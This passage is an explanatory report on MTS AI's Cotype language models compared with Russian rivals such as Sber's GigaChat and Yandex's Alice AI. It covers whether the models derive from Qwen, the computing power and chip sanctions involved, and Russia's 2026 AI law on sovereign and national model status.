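# MTS AI among Russia's developers of large language models

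## MTS AI, its rivals and how their models are made

MTS AI is the artificial intelligence company of MTS, one of Russia's largest mobile operators. It makes Cotype, a family of large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. It aims them much more at organisations, such as banks, manufacturers, retailers and public bodies, than at private users. The company now trades as MWS AI and belongs to MTS Web Services, the group's cloud business, according to *MWS AI научила ИИ-агента Cowork уточнять задачи и самостоятельно доводить многоэтапную работу* (2026), a report on the Russian technology news site CNews.

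Besides Cotype, MWS AI's company profile lists speech recognition, call analytics, a code-completion tool, chatbots and a video surveillance platform with face recognition. It also lists full or partial ownership of other firms, including the face-recognition company VisionLabs and the chip developer Kneron. The profile includes no revenue or staff figures, so readers cannot judge from it how much Cotype matters commercially to MTS.

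MTS AI offers to install its models on the customer's own servers, with no outside connection. A bank can then use a model to sort its clients' complaints without sending the complaints to anyone else's data centre. The customer has to own the machines that run the model, which limits how big a useful model can be.

Four other Russian companies have working language models, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). Sber, the state-run bank and the country's largest lender, makes GigaChat. Yandex, the search company, makes YandexGPT and its successor, Alice AI. T-Bank (formerly Tinkoff) has T-Pro, and the online retailer Wildberries has BerryLM. A law of July 2026 favours Russian-made models, so how much of the work on a model is Russian now matters commercially and legally. This varies between companies and even between models from the same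 company.

### Weights, designs and two ways to train

A language model consists of parameters, or weights, which are numbers adjusted during training that hold what the model has learned. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are pieces of words.

Pre-training from scratch starts with random weights. The model predicts the next token in a text, a program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. The result is a foundation model, a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Further training starts from a foundation model. A developer continues the same process on, for example, Russian text, then trains the model on sample questions with good answers so that it follows instructions. To do this with another company's model, the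 developer needs its weights, which some companies publish for anyone to download, run and train. The most important open-weight models in Russia are Chinese, namely Alibaba's Qwen family and DeepSeek's models.

A model's design, or architecture, determines how its weights are arranged and in what order the computer multiplies them. Two models can share a design without sharing any weights. Several of the Russian disputes stem from people confusing a model's design with its weights.

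### Cotype from 2023 to 2026

Cotype first came to public notice in October 2023, when MTS AI was about to test a language model in customer service. The model would search a client's knowledge base and extract data from telephone conversations. Dmitry Markov, then the company's chief executive, said three pilot projects were running and that banks and job-search services were interested, according to www1.ru's *MTS AI to start testing its neural network in Russia*, which draws on the news agency TASS. The first Cotype Pro was limited to office work, and MTS AI advertised that it could take in a 20-page contract at once.

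Cotype Nano has 1.5 billion parameters, open weights and a licence that allows commercial use. It can handle 32,000 tokens at a time, about 45 pages, and MTS AI measured its speed at about 190 tokens per second on an Nvidia A100 chip and 9.5 on a smartphone. Cotype Pro 2 was again aimed at paying customers. MTS AI extended the limit to 128,000 tokens and named seven industries it planned to serve in 2025 and 2026, with the public sector first on the list. Before the release, the company tested the model for three months at a bank, where it sorted support requests, and at the group's own events service, MTS Live, where it wrote event descriptions.

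MTS AI, by then renamed MWS AI, showed Cotype VL at the Finopolis forum in 2025. The 32-billion-parameter model reads images as well as text. To train it, the team assembled more than 150,000 Russian-language documents with visual content, from contracts and engineering drawings to receipts and handwritten exercise books, and built a tool to generate more examples in the same style. Customers can install the model themselves and train it further on their own data.

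The third generation followed on 15 July 2026. Cotype Pro 3 has 27 billion parameters and Cotype Light 3 has 9 billion; both work with text and images, and MTS AI designed them for agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own (CNews, *MWS AI выпустила ИИ-модель Cotype Pro 3 для решения многошаговых агентских задач*, 2026). In the usual 16-bit format each parameter takes two bytes, so the larger model needs about 54 gigabytes for its weights. That fits on a single large AI accelerator, a chip built for such calculations, which a mid-sized company can afford to own.

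MTS AI released its own agent, Cowork, in October. According to CNews' *MWS AI выпустила универсального ИИ-агента для решения офисных задач в периметре компании* (2026), it connects to a company's mail, calendar, file stores and document systems, and plans and carries out office tasks with the access rights of the employee making the request. An employee can save a routine as a "skill" that specifies, for example, which sources a monthly report draws on, how to check the figures and what format to use. MTS AI, as the vendor, forecasts that the agent will be able to handle up to 90% of repetitive office work with information. Customers can run Cowork on Cotype, on Sber's or Yandex's models, or on open foreign ones, so MTS AI can sell it even to those who don't want its language model.

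Then, in late November, the company published a text encoder for Russian and English that it had trained from scratch. The encoder does a narrower job than Cotype. It turns a passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. To answer an employee's question, an assistant converts the question in the same way, finds the documents whose numbers are closest, and passes them to a large language model, which writes the reply. CNews' *МТС создала с нуля ИИ-модель для поиска по документам и классификации текстов* (2026) describes this process. Encoders are usually far smaller than language models and far cheaper to train, so the release shows that MTS AI can run a full pre-training but gives little evidence of whether it could do so for a model of Cotype's size.

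### Who starts from whose weights

Cotype Nano is very likely Alibaba's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with further training. MTS AI wrote that Cotype Nano is based on the Qwen 2.5 architecture, and its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face carries the tag "qwen2", which identifies the design. Strictly, both statements concern only the design. But MTS AI also described the training data as instruction sets, with computer code, mathematics and synthetic text. Such data teaches an existing model how to respond, but isn't enough to train a working language model from random weights. Alibaba's model is also the same size as Cotype Nano. Both sets of weights are public, so anyone can compare them.

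The origins of the larger Cotype models are less clear. Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, tested Russian models in 2026 and concluded that Cotype is built on Qwen-2.5-32B. bne IntelliNews, which summarised the findings, did not explain how the tests worked or which Cotype model the newspaper had examined. It is very unlikely to have been Cotype Pro 3, which has 27 billion parameters rather than 32 billion, unless MTS AI cut the Qwen model down first. Cotype VL has 32 billion parameters, but Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images would be a more obvious base for it.

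The origin of Cotype Pro 3 is unconfirmed. Its two sizes match two Qwen models, but this is weak evidence because Google's older Gemma 2 also comes in 9 and 27 billion parameters. (Gemma 2 is itself an unlikely base because it handles only text.) MTS AI's promotion of its work is somewhat better evidence. The headline about its encoder includes the words "from scratch", but the headline and opening paragraph about Cotype Pro 3 make no similar claim. A company that had pre-trained a 27-billion-parameter model itself would probably want customers to know. Cotype Pro 3 is therefore more likely to be a foreign model that was trained further, though this is inferred from what MTS AI didn't say.

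*GigaChat Family* (2025) describes Cotype and YandexGPT as not fully pre-trained on Russian texts. This claim deserves some caution because the paper comes from a competitor, the GigaChat team at SaluteDevices, a Sber company. The wording is also imprecise. It would be true of any model that began as Qwen, but GigaChat 3 is not trained only on Russian either, since Sber's training data for it covers ten languages.

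Yandex has been much more open than MTS AI about how its models are made. In documentation quoted by bne IntelliNews, Yandex says it started one training pipeline from the weights of Qwen-2.5-32B-base, and Alice AI LLM from those of Qwen3-235B. Respublica, a Lithuanian outlet, reported that in July 2026 German Gref, the head of Sberbank, publicly called YandexGPT-5 a fine-tuned Qwen, and that Yandex denied it. Both sides may have had a point. "Fine-tuning" usually means a short final adjustment, so a company that has put a great deal of its own data and computing into a model can fairly object to the word, even if the model is partly derived from Qwen.

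YandexGPT models also have different origins. YandexGPT 5 Lite, which has 8 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens of Russian and English text and then on another 320 billion higher-quality tokens, according to the *Digest of models based on YandexGPT 5 Lite*. The length of the first stage suggests that the model was trained from scratch rather than built on Qwen. A finding about one model in a family, including Cotype, therefore may not apply to the others.

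Yandex changed course on 11 September 2026, when it released a search model trained from scratch, as reported in CNews' *«Яндекс» выложил в открытый доступ Alice AI Search Pretrain* (2026). Ten days later it released Alice AI Foundation, which it says it built without any foreign components, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» выпустил мощный суверенный ИИ, хорошо справляющийся с вопросами на русском языке* (2026). Alice AI Foundation is a mixture of experts, a model divided into many sub-networks of which only a few process any given token. It uses 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters at a time. Yandex published the weights and a technical report, which outsiders can use to test its claim. Yandex considers the model an experiment towards a later reasoning model, so the Alice AI that people use may continue to use Qwen for a while.

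The Novaya Gazeta Europe tests traced T-Bank's T-Pro 2.0 to Qwen3-32B and BerryLM to a Qwen model as well. Sber was the only one of the five developers whose model the tests did not trace to Qwen.

### GigaChat and the DeepSeek question

Sber says it built GigaChat 3 Ultra "from scratch", according to *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, an entry in SourceForge's software directory. The entry describes the model as a mixture of experts with 702 billion parameters, 36 billion of them active for each token, trained on 14 trillion tokens. Sber's model card for the next version, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, gives the same size and adds that about 5.5 trillion tokens of the broader training corpus were synthetic, or generated by software. This data consisted of questions and answers derived from source texts, programming problems with solutions, and notes inserted into documents. If the two token counts refer to the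 same corpus, nearly two fifths of the training data was synthetic.

Critics online have accused Sber of relabeling DeepSeek. The designs are clearly similar. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe, Sber's developers have acknowledged that DeepSeek-V3 "inspired" the model, and the card lists two of DeepSeek-V3's distinctive features. One is multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by compressing the data a model stores about the text it has already processed. The other is multi-token prediction, in which the model learns to predict several tokens ahead instead of one. Sber also refers users to DeepSeek's instructions for help with installation.

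None of this shows that Sber took DeepSeek's weights. DeepSeek published its design for others to use, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI followed it closely for Kimi K2, a model with its own weights. The models' sizes are also evidence against a plain copy, since DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and weights made for one shape do not load into another. An engineer could enlarge a copied model by adding sub-networks and training it further, so the sizes alone don't rule out copying. Comparing the weights directly would settle the question, because further training changes weights so little that a copy stays recognisably close to its original, whereas models trained separately from random starts show no such likeness. Sber has put GigaChat's weights online, where anyone with enough storage can make the comparison, which would be unwise if the company were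 hiding a copy.

The model card does not name the software that generated the 5.5 trillion tokens of synthetic data. If some of it was a Chinese model, GigaChat was trained partly on that model's output, though without using its weights. Developers everywhere do this to some degree, but it would slightly weaken the claim that GigaChat was built "from scratch".

Sber has moved further from the DeepSeek design with GigaChat 3.5 Ultra. The model, which Sber showed at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in 2026, has a hybrid architecture with linear attention, according to the Artificial Intelligence Alliance, a Russian industry body with a Sberbank executive as chair of its supervisory board. In ordinary attention, a model compares each token with all those before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a running summary instead,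 so the work only doubles. DeepSeek-V3 has no linear attention layers, so its weights would be hard to reuse in GigaChat 3.5 Ultra.

For MTS AI, the important difference from GigaChat may be size. At one byte per parameter, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra takes up about 700 gigabytes, and Sber's sample configuration spreads it over two servers and sixteen accelerators. A customer who wants to run a model on its own servers will look at Cotype Pro 3 first, whatever model Cotype was derived from.

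### What training from scratch costs

Yandex's documentation explains most clearly why Russian developers start with Qwen. A full training cycle for Alice AI LLM takes "an order of magnitude less time" from Qwen3-235B than from random weights. T-Bank reports an equivalent saving of up to 90%. Both companies have reason to defend the method they chose, but the size of the saving is plausible.

Training Yandex's YaLM-100B, from 2022, took 800 Nvidia A100 chips 65 days, according to the hosting company immers.cloud. That is about 1.25 million chip-hours. If training had needed a tenth as many, the same cluster would have finished in under a week.

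A standard rule of thumb for newer models is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. The rule leaves out failed runs, data preparation and the later stages of training, so the results in the table are useful only for comparing models. The Qwen row assumes 18 trillion tokens, the upper limit Alibaba has given for its Qwen 2.5 models.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens in pre-training | Operations (approx.) |
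|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 32 billion | 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| GigaChat 3 Ultra | 36 billion | 14 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| YandexGPT 5 Lite | 8 billion | 15.3 trillion | 7.4 × 10²³ |
| Alice AI Foundation | 3 billion | 17.5 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ |

A developer who downloads Qwen-2.5-32B thus gets, for free, the benefit of slightly more computation than Sber used to pre-train its largest model. The table also explains how Yandex could train a model from scratch. Because Alice AI Foundation uses so few of its parameters at any one time, it needed about a tenth of the computation used for GigaChat 3 Ultra. That is roughly what further training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen would take, if the tenfold saving holds. Sberbank called the new model "compact", according to Ведомости's *«Яндекс» создал с нуля новую большую языковую модель* (2026), an article in the business daily Vedomosti.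 Sberbank surely meant this as a criticism, but the description is accurate by this measure. The models can't be compared by financial cost because Yandex has not disclosed what its model cost and outside estimates disagree, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *俄Yandex互联网公司开发出大语言模型Alice AI Foundation LLM* (2026), a report by the Chinese service of the Sputnik news agency.

A company that trains a model from scratch needs its own data as well as computing power, whereas one that starts from Qwen benefits from the data Alibaba used. Darth Sahara (2026), in *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля*, recounts from the technical report that Yandex's engineers had to reassemble their collection of texts when the company switched to training from scratch. They doubled the share of factual web pages and enriched the whole collection with a method they had previously used only on selected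 sources, and gained about five percentage points on a test of factual knowledge in Russian. For mathematics, they searched the web for usable material and kept one part in 140,000, which left 27 billion tokens.

The case for this expense is mainly about the future. Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sberbank's management board, argued in July 2026 that Russia needs its own models in case it loses access to foreign ones (Artificial Intelligence Alliance, *Alexander Vedyakhin commented on the potential risks in the event of restrictions*, 2026). Sberbank sells GigaChat, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. The risk is also limited, because nobody can recall weights that a Russian company has already downloaded, so a Cotype built on Qwen would keep working after any ban. MTS AI would lose the next Qwen, and with it the cheap way to build a fourth generation of Cotype.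 Pre-training a model of Cotype Pro 3's size on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations by the same rule of thumb, or some eight times what Yandex used for Alice AI Foundation. A sparser design like Yandex's would cut that sharply, though all 80 billion parameters would still have to fit in the memory of the customer's machines.

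## Chips and computing power after the 2022 sanctions

Pre-training a model of Cotype Pro 3's size takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, far too many for any single chip. An Nvidia A100, the accelerator in most of Russia's known AI supercomputers, can do at most 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and a well-run job achieves perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, one A100 would need more than 600 years, a thousand would need about seven months, and several thousand would need weeks.

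The chips also have to work together. Each chip takes a different batch of text and calculates how the weights should change, then all the chips exchange and average their corrections before starting the next batch. This happens many thousands of times during a training run, so one slow connection holds up every chip. Builders therefore put the chips in one place and link them with a special fast network. A thousand A100s scattered among fifty companies would be almost useless for such a run.

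Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one from scratch. One A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory is enough for Cotype Pro 3, and a customer with more users can add chips that work independently. Further training falls in between. It usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer stores the parameter, its latest correction and averages of earlier corrections. Adjusting all 27 billion parameters takes about 430 gigabytes, or at least six of these chips. Methods that need less memory leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small set of added ones, which a single server can handle.

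### The controls of 2022

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export chips, computers and telecoms equipment to Russia, and said it would refuse most applications. The rules also covered goods made abroad with American technology, including nearly all advanced chips, such as Nvidia's A100, which the Taiwanese company TSMC makes.

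TSMC suspended shipments to Russia immediately after the invasion, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. In June, Taiwan banned exports to Russia of processors that run faster than 25 megahertz or do arithmetic on numbers wider than 32 bits, limits that every modern processor exceeds. TSMC's suspension left more than 300,000 finished or half-finished Russian-designed processors in Taiwan. Baikal Electronics froze production of its server processor, and MCST, which designs the Elbrus line, also lost its only manufacturer. These are general-purpose processors, so losing them did little direct harm to AI training. But the designers of any Russian AI accelerator will have the same problem finding a factory.

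In August 2022 the American government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the A100 or its successor, the H100, to Russia or China. Nvidia had already stopped selling to Russia, so the order affected Russian buyers mainly by making the chips scarcer in China, an obvious place for them to look. The later H200 and B200 are under embargo too. These controls cover all of Russia, so MTS AI can't buy the chips from Nvidia without an American licence, whether or not the company itself is on any government's sanctions list.

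### Grom and the larger machines

MTS has had its own supercomputer, Grom, since 2021. The group's cloud provider installed it in an MTS data centre using Nvidia's ready-made A100 servers, according to MTS AI's *We launched a supercomputer*. Its planned uses included language processing, machine vision and video surveillance (ICT.Moscow's *MTS GROM*). MTS also intended to sell other companies access through its cloud (Data Center Dynamics' *Russian telco MTS reveals Grom supercomputer*), so MTS AI may never have had the whole machine to itself.

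Grom's size can be worked out from TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. TOP500 (2026) adds the cores of the ordinary processors to the 108 computing units in each A100, which makes 992 for a standard server with eight A100s. Grom has 19,840, so it consists of 20 servers with 160 accelerators. (The same sum gives 136 servers for Yandex's Galushkin, which is the published number.)

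With 160 A100s, MTS AI would need nearly four years to pre-train a model like Cotype Pro 3 from scratch. Further training a Qwen model of that size, with a tenth of the computation, would take four to five months if Grom ran nothing else. Training a text encoder with, say, 300 million parameters on two trillion tokens would take about two days. These differences would help explain why MTS AI pre-trained its encoder but probably not Cotype Pro 3.

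The table compares Grom with the machines of Yandex and Sber. The earlier ranks come from RUSSOFT's *Russia Climbs to No.8 in Global Ranking of Supercomputers for Aggregate Performance* (2021), and the latest from OpenNET's *Опубликована 68 редакция рейтинга самых высокопроизводительных суперкомпьютеров* (2026). The accelerator counts for Christofari Neo and Grom are calculated from their core counts.

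| Machine | Owner | Nvidia accelerators | Speed (petaflops) | Rank, Nov 2021 | Rank, Nov 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 1,592 A100 | 21.5 | 19 | 107 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | 1,088 A100 | 16.0 | 36 | 140 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | 1,096 A100 | 12.8 | 40 | 172 |
| Christofari Neo | Sber | 792 A100 | 12.0 | 43 | 181 |
| Christofari | Sber | V100 (older) | 6.7 | 72 | 273 |
| Grom | MTS | 160 A100 | 2.3 | 294 | not listed |

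Grom has dropped off the TOP500 list because the slowest machine in the November 2026 edition runs at 2.85 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). The ranking is a poor measure of a country's AI capacity, because its test uses 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly needs, and many owners of large AI clusters never enter. But it shows how the hardware has aged. Kazakhstan's Alem.Cloud, three places below Chervonenkis, reaches almost the same speed with H200s and, counting by cores in the same way, needs only 464 of them.

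Yandex's three machines have been out of service since Ukrainian drones hit its data centres in October 2026. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, reported attacks on three of the company's six Russian sites in under a week. A fire broke out at one of them, Sasovo, which housed Chervonenkis and Lyapunov. Another, Vladimir, housed Galushkin.

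Accounts of the damage conflict. T-invariant, a Russian-language science news outlet, interviewed computing specialists and concluded that all three supercomputers had probably suffered serious damage. Soot could have entered through cooling systems that draw in outside air, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips might take years (republished by Meduza as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026)). Eleven days later, Yandex said the machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to safer places, where they would resume training foundation models (The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026)). CNews reported that the company gave no restart date.

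Yandex has an incentive to reassure its customers, but it would be unlikely to move wrecked machines. Much of the hardware therefore probably survived, though some may be damaged. The November TOP500 ranking doesn't show whether the machines work, because the list carries old results forward without checking that a machine is running. T-invariant had warned that Russia could fall behind Kazakhstan that month. Russia has not fallen behind on the list, but with Yandex's machines switched off, Sber's two provide about 19 petaflops, against 38 for Kazakhstan's two.

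Sber almost certainly has much more computing power than its two listed machines provide. Training GigaChat 3 Ultra on Christofari Neo would have taken nearly a year, even with no failed runs. A source with inside knowledge of Sber told the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2025) that the bank had accumulated about 9,000 accelerators since February 2022. RFE/RL could not confirm the number, but it is plausible, since 9,000 chips as fast as the A100 would do the same training in about a month. By comparison, Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 accelerators in 2024.

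Yandex and Sber have both trained models from scratch, so the Russia Program goes too far when it writes that Russian companies can only adapt models on small clusters. The statement is closer to the truth for MTS AI, unless the group has accelerators it hasn't disclosed. MTS's cloud business offers GPU resources, and AK&M's *MWS and HSE open admission to Master's degree program in AI* mentions students using them but gives no quantity. When the same business tripled its capacity in Vladivostok, it installed fast general-purpose processors for databases and accounting systems (AK&M's *MWS Cloud has increased cloud capacity in the Far East* (2026)). Such processors are of little use for training language models.

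### Unofficial imports

In *How Russia is losing the AI race*, an article for the independent business outlet The Bell, Mironenko writes that Russian companies had not stocked up on accelerators before the war. The chips cost $30,000 to $40,000 each on the world market, and more in Russia because intermediaries bring them in through third countries. RFE/RL names Kazakhstan as one of these countries, but says Kazakhstan can't get chips quickly or in large quantities either. Indian and Chinese firms are wary of such deals because they could face sanctions themselves.

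The Insider, an investigative outlet, found that server parts reach Russia through shell companies with no website or telephone number. The buyers on paper are mid-sized resellers, but the real customers are often better-known firms. Moscow State University's MSU-270 supercomputer, launched in 2024, contains Nvidia chips that came through a Chinese company, according to T-invariant's *"Sovereign" AI on Chinese Chips*. The tender documents listed the parts under an invented brand, Solar Peak, but the specifications of the cables and modules matched Nvidia's products.

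Embargoed chips are also offered openly in Russia. HSE University's *HPC Cluster "cHARISMa"* lists H100s and H200s, and the cloud provider Selectel advertises both for rent. MTS AI could rent these chips for further training. Pre-training would require hundreds of them on one fast network for months, and Selectel's listing doesn't show that it has that many.

Unofficial imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe, as summarised by bne IntelliNews. The article also says that Nvidia can now use delays in network traffic to work out which country a chip is in, and can block chips in Russia. Such a check requires the chip to exchange messages with a server in a known place, so it would not work on a cluster cut off from the internet. It would therefore threaten a cloud provider more than a bank that runs Cotype on an isolated network.

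### Chinese and Russian accelerators

China is the most obvious alternative supplier. Trivium China's *Russia wants Chinese GPUs* (2026) cites Chinese media reports from May 2026 that Sberbank's German Gref intended to power GigaChat with Chinese chips. According to *消失的大国* (2026), an August article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Gref wants Huawei's Ascend 950PR but faces a long wait because factory capacity is limited and demand from Chinese technology companies is heavy. There is no public sign so far that Huawei has delivered any. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for processing users' prompts and for recommendation systems, and has a related chip for training. Sber's interest in this chip suggests that it wants to serve GigaChat's users more cheaply, and perhaps free its Nvidia chips for training.

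VTB, another state-run bank, has got further and began installing Chinese accelerators in March 2026 for speech recognition, text analysis and generative models, T-invariant reported. A senior executive said the chips worked reliably and required few changes to the bank's systems. An engineer who knows Russia's large supercomputers told the outlet that running models on such chips is quite feasible, but that training new models on them is much harder. Most training software is written for Nvidia hardware, and engineers have to adapt it, including the parts that coordinate thousands of chips.

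This limitation matters less to MTS AI's customers, who mostly need to run a model and perhaps adjust it. If Chinese accelerators become easier to buy than Nvidia's, MTS AI will have to make sure Cotype works well on them. A Qwen-based model would probably have an advantage, since Chinese chipmakers have good reason to support China's most popular open-weight models first.

Russian accelerators are much further away. Baikal's are due around 2029 or 2030, and bne IntelliNews reports that the design already lags behind Nvidia's latest products. It is also unclear who would make them. Huxiu reports that Russian factories can reliably produce chips only at the 180- to 90-nanometre level, and plan to reach 65 and then 28 nanometres between 2027 and 2030. These figures are labels for generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are newer. TSMC makes the A100, a chip from 2020, at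 7 nanometres. According to The Russia Program, the Chinese manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong have been unwilling to produce Russian processors for fear of American sanctions. Sberbank has paid 27 billion roubles for 41.9% of Element, a large Russian electronics group, but the stake won't give it a modern factory within the lifetime of the current models.

### Money and electricity

Russian buyers have a combined $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware, according to bne IntelliNews. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest $635 billion to $665 billion in 2026, roughly 250 to 440 times as much. The American figure also includes land, buildings, power equipment and Amazon's warehouses. If only half of it went to AI hardware, it would still be about 130 to 220 times the Russian amount. Russian buyers also pay more for each chip.

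Denis Filippov, MTS AI's chief executive, has given a similar estimate of Russian spending, forecasting that businesses and public bodies would spend 170 billion roubles on AI in 2025, with 70% going on hardware (bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders* (2025)). That makes about $1.3 billion for hardware.

These sums are hard to reconcile with imports of a few dozen servers. A server's eight accelerators cost $320,000 at $40,000 each, so even a hundred servers would come to less than $100 million, with generous allowance for the other parts and the smugglers' margin. Some of the money presumably goes on Chinese chips, ordinary servers and stock already in Russia, and some may remain unspent. But the gap is so wide that the newspaper may well have undercounted the imports.

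Estimates of Russia's data centre capacity also vary. In July 2026 bne IntelliNews put the total at 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, without defining capacity. The Russia Program gives about 2.6 gigawatts of grid-connected capacity for April 2024, excluding unregistered cryptocurrency mining. Capacity probably did not shrink between those dates. A grid connection also has to cover cooling and room for growth, so it exceeds what the computers themselves use. For comparison, the American company xAI already operates 1.3 gigawatts at a single site near Memphis.

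Finding land for a 60-megawatt data centre in Moscow or St Petersburg can take up to three years, according to The Russia Program, and bne IntelliNews reports that utilities in the Moscow region are refusing to connect new data centres. These are serious obstacles for Sber and Yandex, which serve millions of users from their own data centres. They matter less for MTS AI, because a cluster the size of Chervonenkis draws only about a megawatt and a customer running Cotype Pro 3 on a single server needs a few kilowatts.

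## The 2026 AI law and what customers use

Federal Law No. 243-FZ, which Vladimir Putin signed on 26 July 2026, covers only large foundation models. According to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), these must have at least 1 billion parameters and perform many intellectual tasks at about a human level. Even Cotype Nano, with 1.5 billion parameters, meets the size requirement. The law creates two privileged statuses for Russian models, sovereign and national, and lets the government decide where customers may use only models with one of these statuses. Elsewhere, businesses can still use Chinese models.

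### Sovereign and national models

The developer of a sovereign model must carry out every stage itself and be able to reproduce the whole process, including the training and the starting weights. The developer of a national model may start from someone else's model, Russian or foreign, if it has an open-source licence. *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Denuo, names Qwen and DeepSeek as typical starting points.

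The other conditions are the same for both. The developer must be Russian, meaning that the Russian state, or Russian citizens with no second nationality, control more than half of the votes. MTS is a listed company, so it would have to show that its shareholders meet this condition. Users' requests and data must stay in data centres in Russia that belong to Russian companies. A Russian bank that runs Cotype in its own server room would presumably already comply. The model must also comply with Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values".

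In return, developers get priority for state support, access to government data and an exemption from copyright. The exemption lets them train models on lawfully obtained or openly available works without asking the owners. But a model can receive its status only after it has been built, so a developer that trains on copyrighted texts and then fails the official check may find that the exemption never applied.

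The law's general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The copyright rules, the developers' duties and a requirement that users be able to label AI-generated content take effect on 1 March 2027. If the government reserves a sector for Russian models, organisations in that sector can continue until 1 September 2032 with the models they were already using on 1 March 2027, as long as the data stays in Russia (sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026)).

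A ministry that installs Cotype, or plain Qwen, before March would therefore be safe for five and a half years. That gives MTS AI a reason to sign up public customers this winter, whatever status Cotype later receives. But the protection may be weaker than it seems, because Cotype has had three generations in three years and it is unclear whether an upgraded model would count as one "already in use".

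### The stricter draft of March

The first draft of the law appeared on 18 March 2026 and set the same conditions for sovereign and national models. All development and training had to take place in Russia, and only Russian citizens and companies could do the work or assemble the training data, according to another law firm's guide, BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026). Alibaba trained Qwen in China, so no model that started from Qwen's weights could have qualified.

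The state oil company Rosneft objected that isolated development is technically impossible. Sber and Yandex say they have trained large models from scratch, but they used foreign chips, so Rosneft is right if "isolated" also means without foreign hardware. None of the criteria published so far requires Russian-made chips.

The March draft was in one respect more favourable to models like Cotype, because it handled access to state systems separately, through a register of "trusted" models. To enter the register, a model needed approval from two security agencies, data processing in Russia and sufficient quality for the sector in question. The draft set no condition on which country the model's weights came from, so a Cotype built on Qwen could have qualified as trusted without having national status. The final law has no such register and uses a single status to determine both who receives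 support and who can sell to reserved sectors.

Parliament also removed a ban on cross-border AI services and the rules on liability for harm. Both may return. In July, Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ: антимонопольные риски* (2026), a note by competition lawyers, still listed the March bill among the federal laws in preparation.

### The draft decrees of November

The main decrees implementing the law were still drafts in late November, when the digital ministry published them for comment. Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026), a trade-press report, describes how a model obtains a status. The Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences first tests the model against Russian law and the "cultural context". The developer then applies to the ministry, which checks the documents and consults the security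 agencies. A government commission makes the final decision, and the ministry enters the model in a public register.

The ministry expects developers to spend 498 million roubles (about $6 million) on all this over six years, according to *«Суверенность» модели обойдется ИИ-разработчикам почти в 500 млн рублей* (2026), an article in the business daily Kommersant. It counts 1,490 companies that the rules could affect because they own registered Russian software with signs of AI. The average cost would be about 334,000 roubles per company. Very few of them are likely to have their own foundation model, so the actual applicants will each pay more, but still little by industry standards.

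A requirement on computing power could cost far more. Every cluster that a developer uses would need a capacity of at least 1 exaflops (a billion billion operations a second) for a national model and 4 for a sovereign one. Коммерсантъ does not say what kind of arithmetic the ministry has in mind, which greatly affects how demanding the requirement is. The ministry can hardly mean the 64-bit arithmetic of the TOP500 ranking, because only a handful of machines in the world reach 1 exaflops by that measure, and none of them is Russian.

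In 16-bit arithmetic, 1 exaflops takes about 3,200 of Nvidia's A100 chips, or about 1,000 H100s. MTS's supercomputer Grom has a twentieth of that computing power, and even Yandex's Chervonenkis has only half. The developer of a sovereign model would need about 12,800 A100s or 4,000 H100s. Sber may have enough if most of its reported 9,000 accelerators are newer than the A100 and it runs them in large clusters.

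The threshold would be a poor test of whether a model is Russian. By the rule of thumb used earlier for estimating training time, Grom could have trained Yandex's Alice AI Foundation from scratch in about six months, but the resulting model would not have counted as national under the draft. MTS AI could rent a bigger cluster, since the law requires the data centre's owner to be Russian but apparently not to be the developer, though the most obvious owners of such clusters are its competitors.

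The draft may also be meant more narrowly than it is worded. If "every cluster" included customers' own machines, no model that runs on a single server in a bank could qualify. That would make little sense for a law meant to keep data under Russian control. MTS AI has a strong interest in clarifying this before the rules take effect, which the ministry plans for 1 March 2027.

### Which models could qualify

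The government has not yet given either status to any model. The table's last column is an inference from the law and what is known about each model's origin, and does not account for the computing requirement.

| Model | Starting point | Highest likely status |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra (Sber) | Random weights, according to Sber | Sovereign |
| Alice AI Foundation (Yandex) | Random weights, according to Yandex | Sovereign |
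| Alice AI LLM (Yandex) | Qwen | National |
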